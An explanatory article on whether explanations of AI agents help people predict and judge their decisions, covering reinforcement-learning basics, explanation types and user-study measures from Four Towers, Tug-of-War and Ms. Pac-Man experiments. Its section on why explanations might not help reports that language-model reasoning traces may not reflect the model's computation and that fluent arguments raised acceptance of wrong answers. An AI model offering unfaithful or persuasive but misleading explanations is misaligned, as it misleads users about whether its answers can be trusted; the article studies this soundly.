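# Do explanations of an AI agent's behaviour help people predict and judge its decisions?

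## What it means to understand an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as winning a game or completing a task with software tools. People who rely on an agent need some idea of what it will do, why, and when its decisions are bad. The field of explainable AI tries to help them with explanations, which here means any display or text intended to show a person why an agent acted as it did. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve people's understanding, and many have used games.

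*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises a series of such experiments at Oregon State University. In the later ones, a person watches two AI agents play Tug-of-War, a strategy game the team built with the StarCraft II editor. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. The board has two lanes. In each round, a player can buy buildings that produce troops, or pylons that raise its income. The troops then march down their lane and fight without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. If every base survives forty rounds, the player with the weakest base loses. The viewer can consult the replay and some explanations, and must decide when, if ever,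 to let the agent play on their behalf.

Khanna and colleagues have in mind more serious decisions of the same form. A test pilot must decide when a human should override a new AI-powered aircraft, and a caregiver must decide when to follow a system's advice about a grandparent. Overall accuracy statistics are of limited use to them because each is responsible for a particular case.

### Explaining, predicting and judging

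The viewer's decision draws on several abilities that are all called "understanding" in everyday speech. They are explaining why the agent took a past action, predicting what it will do next, and judging whether a decision was good. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that the field should think of understanding as a set of human abilities. That advice is sound here because a person can have any of these abilities without the others.

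Suppose the agent has bought marines for the top lane in each of the last five rounds. Anna notices the pattern and correctly predicts marines again, but she does not know why the agent wants them or whether it should. Ben has studied the explanation for round five and correctly says that the agent bought marines because it expected the opponent to send immortals. He cannot say what it will do in round six, because that depends on a forecast he has not seen. Carla, a strong player, sees that the opponent is building up banelings and knows that more marines would be a blunder, but she did not predict the purchase and cannot explain it.

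Real participants can also describe an agent better without predicting its actions better. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) had 124 people study an agent in a simpler game, in which a tank must attack one of four quadrants. People who saw both of the study's explanations later wrote descriptions of the agent that scored significantly higher than those of people who saw none. The study also paused at fourteen of the agent's decisions to question participants. At three of these, the people who saw both explanations were the worst at predicting the agent's move, and the people who saw none were the best.

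When people judge an agent's decisions, they can look for failures or faults, a distinction Khanna and colleagues borrow from software engineering. A failure is a decision that falls short of a knowledgeable user's standards, and a fault is an error in the agent's reasoning. A fault doesn't always cause a failure. The tank agent had learned to predict heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even from actions that attacked enemies, but it seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Someone who watched only its moves would have found little to object to. Carla can catch failures by knowing the game well, but she needs some access to the agent's reasons to catch faults and tell a sound decision from a lucky guess.

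Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's own idea of how something works, which the person uses to explain and predict what it does. According to Anderson and colleagues, a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour, and a very good one lets them predict it. Their own data fit this ranking only loosely. At one of the three awkward decision points, people without explanations answered correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, which is a useful rule of thumb but hardly a very good model of the agent. Mental models can also be hard to change. Khanna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tullio and others in which explanations corrected some misconceptions but left the overall structure of people's models largely unchanged.

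### How an agent comes to act as it does

What an explanation can show depends on what is inside the agent. At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The notation π(s) = a means that the policy π selects action a in state s. Some policies give a probability for each action instead of selecting one.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. Each action brings a new state and a number, the reward, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17,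 which encourages the agent to take the quicker route.

A widely used method, Q-learning, shows how a policy comes out of this. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After every action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values an attack at 10 points. It attacks, earns 20, and finds that its best next action has an estimated value of 50. With γ = 0.9, the attack's value based on this experience is 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 10 to 15.5. After many thousands of such corrections, the policy is to pick the action with the highest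 Q-value. The procedure does not produce a reason that a person could read. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that reinforcement learning agents "learn how to act but not how to explain themselves".

An agent of this sort is called model-free because it has no model of the world. The tank agent, for example, compares the scores of four possible attacks and takes the highest, without explicitly predicting what will happen next. A model-based agent learns a model of the world and plans with it. Dodge and colleagues gave their Tug-of-War agent a learned model that predicts the state of the game one round ahead, a ranker that discards unpromising actions, and a value function that estimates how good a position is. At each decision point, the agent generates possible purchases for itself and its opponent,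 predicts the resulting states, repeats the process from those states, and scores the final positions. Planning this way usually requires less experience of the real environment, but it depends on the model's accuracy.

Language-model agents fit neither description neatly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to treat a language model as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action. The tank agent has four possible actions, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a language model's options at 32,000 to 128,000 for every fragment it writes, and recommends model-free training because the dynamics of language are too complex to model. Some developers do add world models to these agents, successfully according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But a language model learns most of what it knows by predicting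 human text, before any training with rewards, and it ordinarily gives an observer neither a short list of scored moves nor a search tree. A user can ask it for its reasons and get a fluent reply, but that reply is another output of the model and may not describe how the model reached its decision.

### Kinds of explanation

Several kinds of explanation address a single decision. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affected the choice. One way to make it is to alter an object in the scene, such as by turning a friend into an enemy, and measure how much the agent's Q-values change, with brighter marks for larger changes. Reward decomposition splits the expected reward, Q(s, a), into a sum of parts by source, such as "damage to enemy forts" and "damage to friendly forts", and draws each part as a bar. By comparing the bars for two actions, a person can see which trade-off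 decided the choice. For a model-based agent, a look-ahead tree shows the futures the agent considered, with the current state at the root and possible actions as branches.

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, or what would have had to be different for it to choose another action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives the example of an agent that controls a soldier and goes north to shield a villager from a skeleton. If the villager had been three tiles closer, the soldier would have had time to attack the nearest skeleton instead. Written reasons explain the agent's behaviour in sentences. A program can produce them by filling in templates from the agent's internal quantities, or a language model can write them, sometimes to explain its own output.

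Other explanations describe the whole policy. A policy summary uses selected moments or a description to convey how the agent behaves in general. The HIGHLIGHTS method, for example, uses the agent's Q-values to find important states and shows short clips around them. Another approach is to train a simple, readable decision tree to imitate an opaque policy.

The difference matters to someone deciding whether to delegate. Ben's explanation covers only round five, and he has to work out what carries over to other situations. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so piecing together its policy from explanations of single actions is slow. A summary covers more of the agent's behaviour but may leave out the reasons for it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 176 works with methods for explaining policies,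 90 for single actions and only 13 for sequences of actions. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, just 55 tested their method on users, so most of these techniques have no published evidence that they improve people's understanding.

Beechey and colleagues show that explanations can mislead when they blur the differences between an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (the reward it goes on to collect) and its predictions (its estimates of that reward). This mistake is easy to make with reward bars, which display the agent's own predictions. A viewer who reads them as a forecast of what will really happen accepts the agent's errors along with its reasons.

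### Terms used in the experiments

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to compare people who get it with a control group that does the same task under the same conditions without it. In the tank study, the control group saw the game, the agent's actions and the score. The other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group happens to contain all the good players, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the explanation.

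That study had a between-subject design, in which each person experiences only one condition. In a within-subject design, each person experiences several, for instance predicting an agent's moves first without explanations and then with them. This requires fewer participants, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill. The drawback is carry-over, in which people bring what they learned about an agent in one condition into the next. This is a particular problem when the study is about what people have learned.

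The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. In the tank study, participants who saw both explanations did better than those who saw none (p = .005). The researchers also compared everyone who saw saliency maps with everyone who did not, and they called that difference marginally significant (p = .086). This second result leaves open whether the maps helped.

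A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, especially in a large study, so good reports also give an effect size, which measures how big the difference is. The effect size can be a plain gap, such as ten more correct predictions in a hundred, or a gap relative to the spread of scores. For example, if two groups average 60 and 65, and individual scores typically lie about 10 points from their group's average, the standardised effect is 5/10, or 0.5. But a small study can miss an effect large enough to matter.

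### Why an explanation might not help

An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what produced the decision. The Oregon State team avoided this in the tank study by drawing the displays directly from the agent's inputs and outputs, without simplification. A decision tree that imitates a policy may match it on most moves but misrepresent the rest. There is more doubt about reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or while it answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite evidence that traces are not faithful records of a model's computation. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of the traces, which are a further step removed from that computation.

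Faithful explanations can overwhelm people. The full search tree of the Tug-of-War agent captures the complete rationale for each decision, but it is so large that the team tried several designs before finding a usable way to display part of it. Even two modest charts can be hard to take in. In the tank study, people who had both kinds of explanation took more extra time at every decision point than the extra times for each kind added together. They also accounted for 17 of the 27 times someone ran out of time.

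An explanation can also persuade people to accept an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. A language model can argue for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so the presence of an argument is little evidence that the answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems that their participants, high-school graduates, mostly could not solve themselves. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57% of them as correct, while those who also read an argument for each answer accepted 66%. The second group also judged more of the answers correctly, but the difference was smaller (58% against 54%).

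## How researchers measure whether people understand an agent

Whether an explanation seems to help often depends on what a study measures. Palod and colleagues checked people's judgements against the correct answers and found that the AI's arguments helped little. If they had asked only how convincing people found the arguments, the arguments would probably have seemed successful. Similarly, Anna, who can predict the agent's purchases but cannot explain them, would do well in a study that scores predictions and badly in one that scores written descriptions.

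### Predicting the agent's actions and goals

In a prediction task, a researcher shows a person the agent's situation and asks what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers define this formally as whether the person can name the action π(s), given a state s and an explanation of the policy π. The researcher can easily check the answer by running the agent. To make the test harder, the researcher can ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent rates lowest.

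But a person can predict correctly without understanding the agent. Someone guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and someone who knows the game can pick the sensible move, which an agent that plays well will often choose too. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a group without explanations. The task also rules out explanations that mention the next action, since they give away the answer. And predicting one action out of thousands may be of little use.

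Researchers can instead ask people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, after training several agents in the same environment with different reward functions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did this with 100 people and the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth had learned to lose a life as fast as it could. Each person saw four types of explanation and chose among the four goals. They did best with a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, answering correctly 53.0% of the time. With saliency maps, they were correct 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

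Two other results in that study show how scores for goal prediction can mislead. When explanations described the rewards that the agent expected over the next 40 steps, people identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time but were close to chance on the other three. Only the life-losing agent expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. When the explanation was a sentence stating the agent's next action, people recognised the survival agent 46.5% of the time. However, they answered "survive" to 144 of the 400 questions, and answering it that often would have made them right about this agent 36% of the time even if they had ignored the explanations.

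Sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge to reach a villager, lie between an agent's next move and its final goal. Developers may well care most about these, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. An agent that just picks the action with the highest Q-value may have no internal equivalent of "cross the bridge". Researchers therefore have to label the agent's behaviour by hand, and people score well if they interpret it as the researchers did.

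Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people what would have to change for the agent to act differently. The person looks for an altered state s′ in which the policy π chooses a different action, so that π(s′) ≠ π(s), or chooses some particular action. People might choose from a list of changes, such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager, or they might edit the scene themselves. This tests whether they know what the action depends on. Anna expects marines because the agent has bought them five times, but she would not know what would make it stop. A researcher can check an answer by running the policy on the altered state, but verifying that no smaller change would have worked takes much more computation. The test is of little use for counterfactual explanations because they usually contain the answer.

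All these measures suit a person inspecting an agent. For people who work alongside one, Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring how well the team completes its task and how often its members get in each other's way or attempt the same job. Team scores are close to what matters in practice, but a team can do well without any explanation.

### Giving credit for near misses

Most studies score a prediction as right or wrong. If the agent has many possible actions, exact predictions are rare in every group and scores bunch near zero, a floor effect. Easy decisions can produce a ceiling effect, with scores bunched near the top. Both effects can hide real differences. For example, if an explanation turned wild guesses into near misses, people's scores would stay at zero. One version of StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step, so a study that asked for the exact action would probably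 never record a correct answer.

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, use the agent's own scores to give partial credit. Let â be the action that the agent chose and aᵢ the action that person i predicted. If V(a) is the value that the agent assigns to action a, the loss in value is:

LV = V(â) − V(aᵢ)

If R(a) is the action's place in the agent's ranking, with 1 for the best, the loss in rank is:

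LR = R(aᵢ) − R(â)

(The paper writes the second subtraction in reverse order but reports the losses as positive numbers.) A correct prediction has a loss of zero on both measures, and a prediction of the agent's third choice has a loss of two ranks.

Loss in value and loss in rank can give different scores to the same mistake. In the researchers' board game, an action's value is the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. On the first move that people had to predict, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second-best at 0.2009. On the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. A person who predicted the second-best square both times would lose one rank each time, but the loss in value would be 0.0109 on the first move and 0.0427 on the second, about four times as much. Loss in rank leaves out this difference but is easier to interpret, especially if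 the agent's values have no natural meaning. The researchers also convert ranks into school grades, with an A for predicting any of the agent's top four squares, a B for the next four, and so on down to an F for anything below sixteenth place.

Their third measure, modified rank-biased overlap, scores a whole group. It compares the agent's ranking of the squares with a ranking by how many people in the group predicted each one. It calculates the share of entries the two lists have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then averages these shares, giving the most weight to the top places. The score is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they match exactly.

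The modification changes how short lists are scored. Everyone in one group correctly predicted the agent's fourth move, so that group's list had a single entry. The standard formula gave it only 0.57 because it kept dividing by a growing depth after the list ended. Another group split its votes between the best and third-best squares and received 0.65. In the modified version, the divisor stops growing when the shorter list ends, and the scores become 1.000 and 0.955 respectively. Each group still gets only one score, whereas the usual significance tests need a spread of individual scores. Researchers could get that spread by asking each person to rank several likely moves.

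Researchers can give partial credit for a prediction only if the agent scores its options. When a policy outputs just an action, they can only mark the prediction right or wrong.

### A test with 86 people

Koujalgi and colleagues tested their measures on 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. The agent played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses on a board of nine by four squares, where a player needed four in a row to win. Three displays could explain the agent's play. One showed how it had scored all 36 squares at each decision so far, one placed a small chart of past scores on every square of the board, and one sorted the squares from best to worst. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight groups, one for each combination of displays, from none to all three.

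Participants watched an agent called Sky play three games against different opponents. They then predicted four of Sky's moves in another game, choosing a square and giving their reasons each time. They could look at the displays for earlier moves but not for the one they were predicting.

Of the 86 people, 10 predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. Random guessing would produce two or three correct answers per move, so people did about as well as chance on the second and third moves. But on the second move, 53 people (61.6%) chose the same square, which was one of the agent's top four. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't distinguish them from people who guessed at random and got it wrong.

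Scored as right or wrong, the groups did not differ significantly on any move. With loss in rank, the researchers found one significant difference, on the first move (p = .042). The groups' average losses on that move were:

| Displays | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0.100 |
| Over time | 5.1 | 0.047 |
| On the board | 7.2 | 0.066 |
| Best to worst | 7.1 | 0.064 |
| Over time + on the board | 9.6 | 0.084 |
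| Over time + best to worst | 6.5 | 0.058 |
| On the board + best to worst | 15.4 | 0.136 |
| All three | 6.8 | 0.065 |

The group with the on-the-board and best-to-worst displays did worst, and without it the difference between the groups disappeared (p = .68).

Chance explains this result at least as well as the idea that these two displays confuse people. The group had only 13 members. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests, and four independent tests at the .05 level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. People with either display alone lost fewer ranks than people with none, and people with all three lost 6.8, so the two displays would have to be harmful together but harmless when a third was added. Koujalgi and colleagues present the data mainly as an illustration and say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough. When they rescored the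 tank study the same way, they found no differences between its groups.

The choice between rank and value also matters in these results. On the fourth move, people with only the best-to-worst display were off by an average of 2.8 ranks but lost 0.168 in value. The worst group on the first move lost less value, even though it was more than fifteen ranks off. The agent could win immediately on the fourth move, so even a highly ranked square was much worse than the winning one.

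Better scoring can remove a floor effect caused by refusing credit for near-optimal answers, but it cannot separate groups of people who all give much the same answer. Nearly everyone saw the winning move, including people with no explanations. On the second and third moves, where the agent could get three in a row, many people picked the same good square that the agent had narrowly rejected. School grades moved these results from the floor to the ceiling, because most people now got an A. Answers varied enough for a comparison only on the first move. Researchers who want to compare explanations therefore need decisions on which people disagree, as well as a finer scale.

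Some participants may also not have tried hard. They received $20 however well they predicted, and a few wrote that Sky's moves seemed hard to predict or that they had little reason for their choice.

### Scoring people's descriptions

Ben can explain what the agent did in round five, but he would get little credit in a prediction task. Researchers can find out what he knows by asking him to describe how the agent works and scoring his answer against a rubric.

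In the tank study, Anderson and colleagues asked participants at the end of the session to describe the steps in the agent's approach. They then drew up 18 codes, each for an idea that might appear in an answer. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers. Their agreement, calculated as the number of codes both had applied divided by the number either had applied, was over 80%. One of them coded the rest. Participants earned 25% for each of four basic concepts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. They earned a little extra for finer points, such as that the agent cares about its *future* score, and lost a little for errors, such as saying that it tried to preserve its own health. Changing the size of these small bonuses and deductions had little effect on how the groups compared.

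Such descriptions can reveal ideas that no multiple-choice question anticipated. But longer answers tend to score higher, and the scores depend on what the researchers consider basic. People may also repeat what was on the screen. Most of those who wrote that the tank agent was maximising its score had seen the reward bars, which display expected points. They may have understood the agent better, or they may just have picked up the right words from the display. A prediction task is less prone to this problem because people have to apply what they have read to a new situation.

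### Counting the faults people find

Carla's ability is to notice when something is wrong. Researchers can measure it by giving people an agent with known faults and comparing their reports with the list. Two numbers are necessary:

recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults

precision = real faults reported ÷ all reports

Suppose an agent has ten faults, and Carla makes eight reports, six of which correctly identify different faults. Her recall, the share of faults she found, is 6/10, or 60%. Her precision, the share of her reports that were correct, is 6/8, or 75%. A person who objects to everything the agent does could reach 100% recall with very low precision. A person who reports only one obvious fault would have 100% precision but 10% recall. Khanna and colleagues used both measures to score their experiment on guided review.

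Both depend on a complete list of faults, which is hard to get outside a laboratory. One solution is to plant faults. *To Err Is Human* (2025) studied an AI system that looks for mistakes in published research papers. To estimate precision, people reviewed 316 mistakes the system had flagged in 60 papers. To estimate recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the system caught, since nobody could know how many mistakes the papers already contained.

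If the researchers' list of an agent's flaws is incomplete, a person who spots a real flaw missing from it may be marked wrong. *PROBE* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared AI coding agents' bug reports with the bugs that the software's maintainers later fixed. Precision, the share of reports that matched a fixed bug, was only about 7%, but a panel of language models judged most of the unmatched reports to be valid. The agents had largely found real bugs of a different kind from those the maintainers fixed.

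Some settings may have no correct list. Khanna and colleagues point out that only the caregiver knows how their grandparent behaves, and that several responses could turn out well.

### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation helped. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, found that researchers often use questionnaires in which people rate their own understanding on a five- or seven-point scale.

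*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely used scale for explanation satisfaction, defined as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system. People rate statements, for example that the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, or lets them judge when to trust the system. To test the scale, the researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped a confusing item about irrelevant details. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technologies such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large but only marginally significant difference. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the test doesn't show whether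 the scale can distinguish a useful explanation from one that merely sounds good.

Trust questionnaires also fail to show whether people's trust is warranted. Participants in *Features of Explainability* (2022) rated an app on statements such as "I am confident in the app" and "I am wary of the app", and wariness lowered the trust score. But wariness is the right response to an unreliable app, so a researcher who treats higher trust as an improvement will favour explanations that make people trust bad agents. Counting how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice avoids this problem, because it takes into account whether the advice was right.

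People can also be wrong about their own understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) distinguishes how well people think they have understood an explanation from how well they actually have, and predicts that the two will differ because people may hold misconceptions or not know what they are missing. Laypeople tend to overestimate their grasp of complex systems, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. The same questionnaire can therefore give different results before and after a test.

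Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) directly compared ratings with performance in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim US Social Security benefits. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best answer after making a choice. A third of the participants also received a useful explanation, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third received an empty one, for instance that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest received none. In ten test scenarios without help, people who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, against 3.05 for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant. Yet those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half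 a point on a seven-point scale, so a researcher using only that rating would have missed the difference in performance.

Towers and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their Ms. Pac-Man study. People rated their understanding of the training videos and of the sentences stating the next action almost equally (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), but they identified 53.0% of the goals with the videos and only 28.7% with the sentences. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on such a sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People rated the forecasts of future rewards lowest for ease and understanding, but identified more goals with them than with the sentences or the saliency maps.

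Gyevnar and Towers see results of this kind as a reason to test what people can do with an explanation. They add that ratings can change with the wording of a question and the mix of people who answer it. They would still keep ratings, though. People are unlikely to use an explanation they dislike, however informative, and ratings are the simplest way to learn what they like. Confidence ratings are also needed to detect false confidence, which can leave people worse off than having no explanation.

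Some ratings do track performance. In the Social Security study, people who felt better prepared by the practice session made smaller errors in the test (r = −0.39), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.32). (The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship.) But people gave these ratings after the test, in which they had seen their error on every answer, so they may have been reporting how well they had done. Shymanski and colleagues likewise conclude that the ratings reflected performance more than the quality of the explanations. They also note evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than laypeople's, but they could not test this with their own sample.

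Objective tests can also measure the wrong thing. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned against relying on either ratings or artificial tasks. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary of the paper, neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models predict well how much explanations help a human and an AI work as a team, so researchers who care about teamwork should measure the team's performance. Similarly, being good at predicting an agent's next move is not enough for deciding when to overrule it.

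### Time and workload

Researchers often record how long people take to answer, since an explanation that takes ten minutes to decipher may be useless in practice. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring time alongside other measures but call it very noisy. A slow answer can be a sign of confusion or careful thought. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who spent more time overall were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.325), which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Koujalgi and colleagues left speed out of their scoring because they wanted to encourage careful reasoning and avoid penalising people who gather all the available information before deciding.

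To measure effort more directly, many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) lists the six aspects of a task that people rate: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. The original procedure weights the six ratings to produce a total, though some studies found that weighted and unweighted totals were highly correlated. People fill in the form after the task, so it records the effort they remember. Researchers have used it to study subjects ranging from aviation to scrollbars, and *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that some scholars suspect its popularity is partly due to academic tradition.

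Critics object that a single workload total hides which aspect of the task was hard. This especially matters for explanations, because some of the effort they require is worthwhile. Khanna and colleagues draw on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the effort caused by a clumsy presentation from the effort of building an understanding. The general advice is to reduce the first and increase the second. An explanation that makes people think hard about the agent could raise the total as much as a badly labelled chart does. A lower total is therefore an advantage only if people still understand the agent at least as well.

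### Repairing a broken agent

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai, Gyevnar and colleagues (2026) argue that each way of testing explanations assumes a different definition of understanding. Satisfaction ratings define understanding as a feeling that enough people share, while prediction tasks define it as the ability to foresee outputs. They propose another definition: "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks." Their paper describes a planned benchmark, EvalXRL, and reports no results.

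The plan is to damage reinforcement learning agents in known ways and see whether explanations help a developer repair them. In one environment, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1, and pits that subtract 5. One of the planned faults changes the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure three steps away is then worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 to the agent instead of 9.8. That is less than a small treasure right next to it, so the agent goes for small treasures. In other environments, a data centre's cooling agent receives temperature readings that are 5°C too high, and an agent that learned to control traffic lights at quiet times has to handle rush hour.

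The developer will be a language model working as a coding agent, because human participants would cost far more. It can read the code, run experiments, retrain the broken agent, and use an explanation method as often as its budget allows, for instance to check a hunch that an earlier explanation suggested. The repair score is:

(P_post − P_broken) ÷ (P_clean − P_broken)

Here P_post is the agent's performance after the repair, P_broken is its performance before the repair, and P_clean is the performance of an undamaged agent. The main score is limited to the range 0 to 1. If the undamaged agent earns 100 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the repair recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, so the score is 0.75.

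A capable coding agent might fix the fault without any explanation, so the researchers will subtract its score without one. If the agent scores 0.75 with an explanation and 0.60 without, the explanation method gets credit for 0.15. The researchers will also test the agent with a plain description of the fault, as a rough guide to how much any explanation could help. They plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

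They expect different methods to help with different faults, which would make a single ranking misleading. They also expect that even a plain description of the fault won't always lead to a perfect repair, because fixing a problem can be harder than diagnosing it. Their boldest hypothesis is that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. To detect this, they will also calculate scores without the lower limit of 0, so that a repair that makes the agent worse gets a negative score.

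This would avoid several weaknesses of the other measures. The developer gets no credit for a sense of understanding or for using the right words, and partial repairs earn partial scores. But the developer is a language model, which limits the benchmark as a test of human understanding. The model reads structured text differently from the way people read charts, and it may recognise standard bugs from its training data. Rachum and colleagues propose comparing its judgements with those of about a dozen people with software experience, and regard the benchmark as a filter until someone has done so. In their view, a method that fails to help the language model is unlikely to help a person, while one that succeeds still needs a test with people. They also concede that a method could raise the repair score without producing understanding. Moreover, a caregiver or a test pilot usually cannot retrain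 the system and has to decide whether to follow it as it is.

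## Experiments that explain one decision at a time

Like Ben, people who see explanations of single decisions have to work out the agent's general habits from particular cases. The tank study tested in unusual detail whether people can do this. Its game is called Four Towers, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment more fully than the 2019 paper does.

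### The Four Towers experiment

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map. The four quadrants around it hold forts, towns, cities or enemy tanks, and the agent must attack one of them. It gains points by damaging and destroying enemies, and loses points when it or its friends take damage. Large forts have more health than small ones and shoot back harder. After destroying its target, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, so attacking a large fort may bring more points now but shorten the tank's life. A run ends when the tank dies. The experiment's fourteen decisions came from four runs.

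The researchers chose 124 people from 208 volunteers at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Most of them (97) had played real-time strategy games, the kind used in the study, for at least ten hours, and about half studied engineering. Four groups of about thirty saw no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars, or both maps and bars. The researchers randomly assigned these conditions to 55 sessions of up to six people, not to individuals, so results from people in the same session may be less independent than the statistical tests assume.

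Participants first took a 20-minute tutorial. For each decision, they then saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. After that, they saw the agent's choice and, in three of the groups, an explanation of it. An explanation could therefore help them predict only later decisions.

### How to read reward bars and saliency maps

At decision 1, the map held a large enemy fort, a small enemy fort and two friendly objects. The agent attacked quadrant 2 and gained 121 points, 21 for damage and 100 for destroying the target. Koujalgi and colleagues list the values the agent gave its four options: 31, −28, −284 and −313. The highest value was only 31 because these values also include the rewards and penalties the agent expected later in the run.

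The agent used a separate neural network to estimate each of six types of reward, then added the estimates to get the value of an attack. The table shows how the reward bars for its two best options could have looked. The totals are real, but the split between reward types is invented.

| Expected points from | Chosen attack | Second-best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +20 | +25 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +90 | +60 |
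| Friendly fort damaged | −30 | −48 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −40 | −55 |
| Town or city damaged | −4 | −4 |
| Town or city destroyed | −5 | −6 |
| Total | 31 | −28 |

The chosen attack leads by 59 points. Enemy forts account for 25 of those points, lower expected harm to friendly forts for 33, and towns and cities for 1. The actual screen had 24 bars, six for each of the four possible attacks.

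The penalties for harming friendly forts came from the way the agent learned. It used a method called SARSA, which updates the estimate for each reward type c as follows:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

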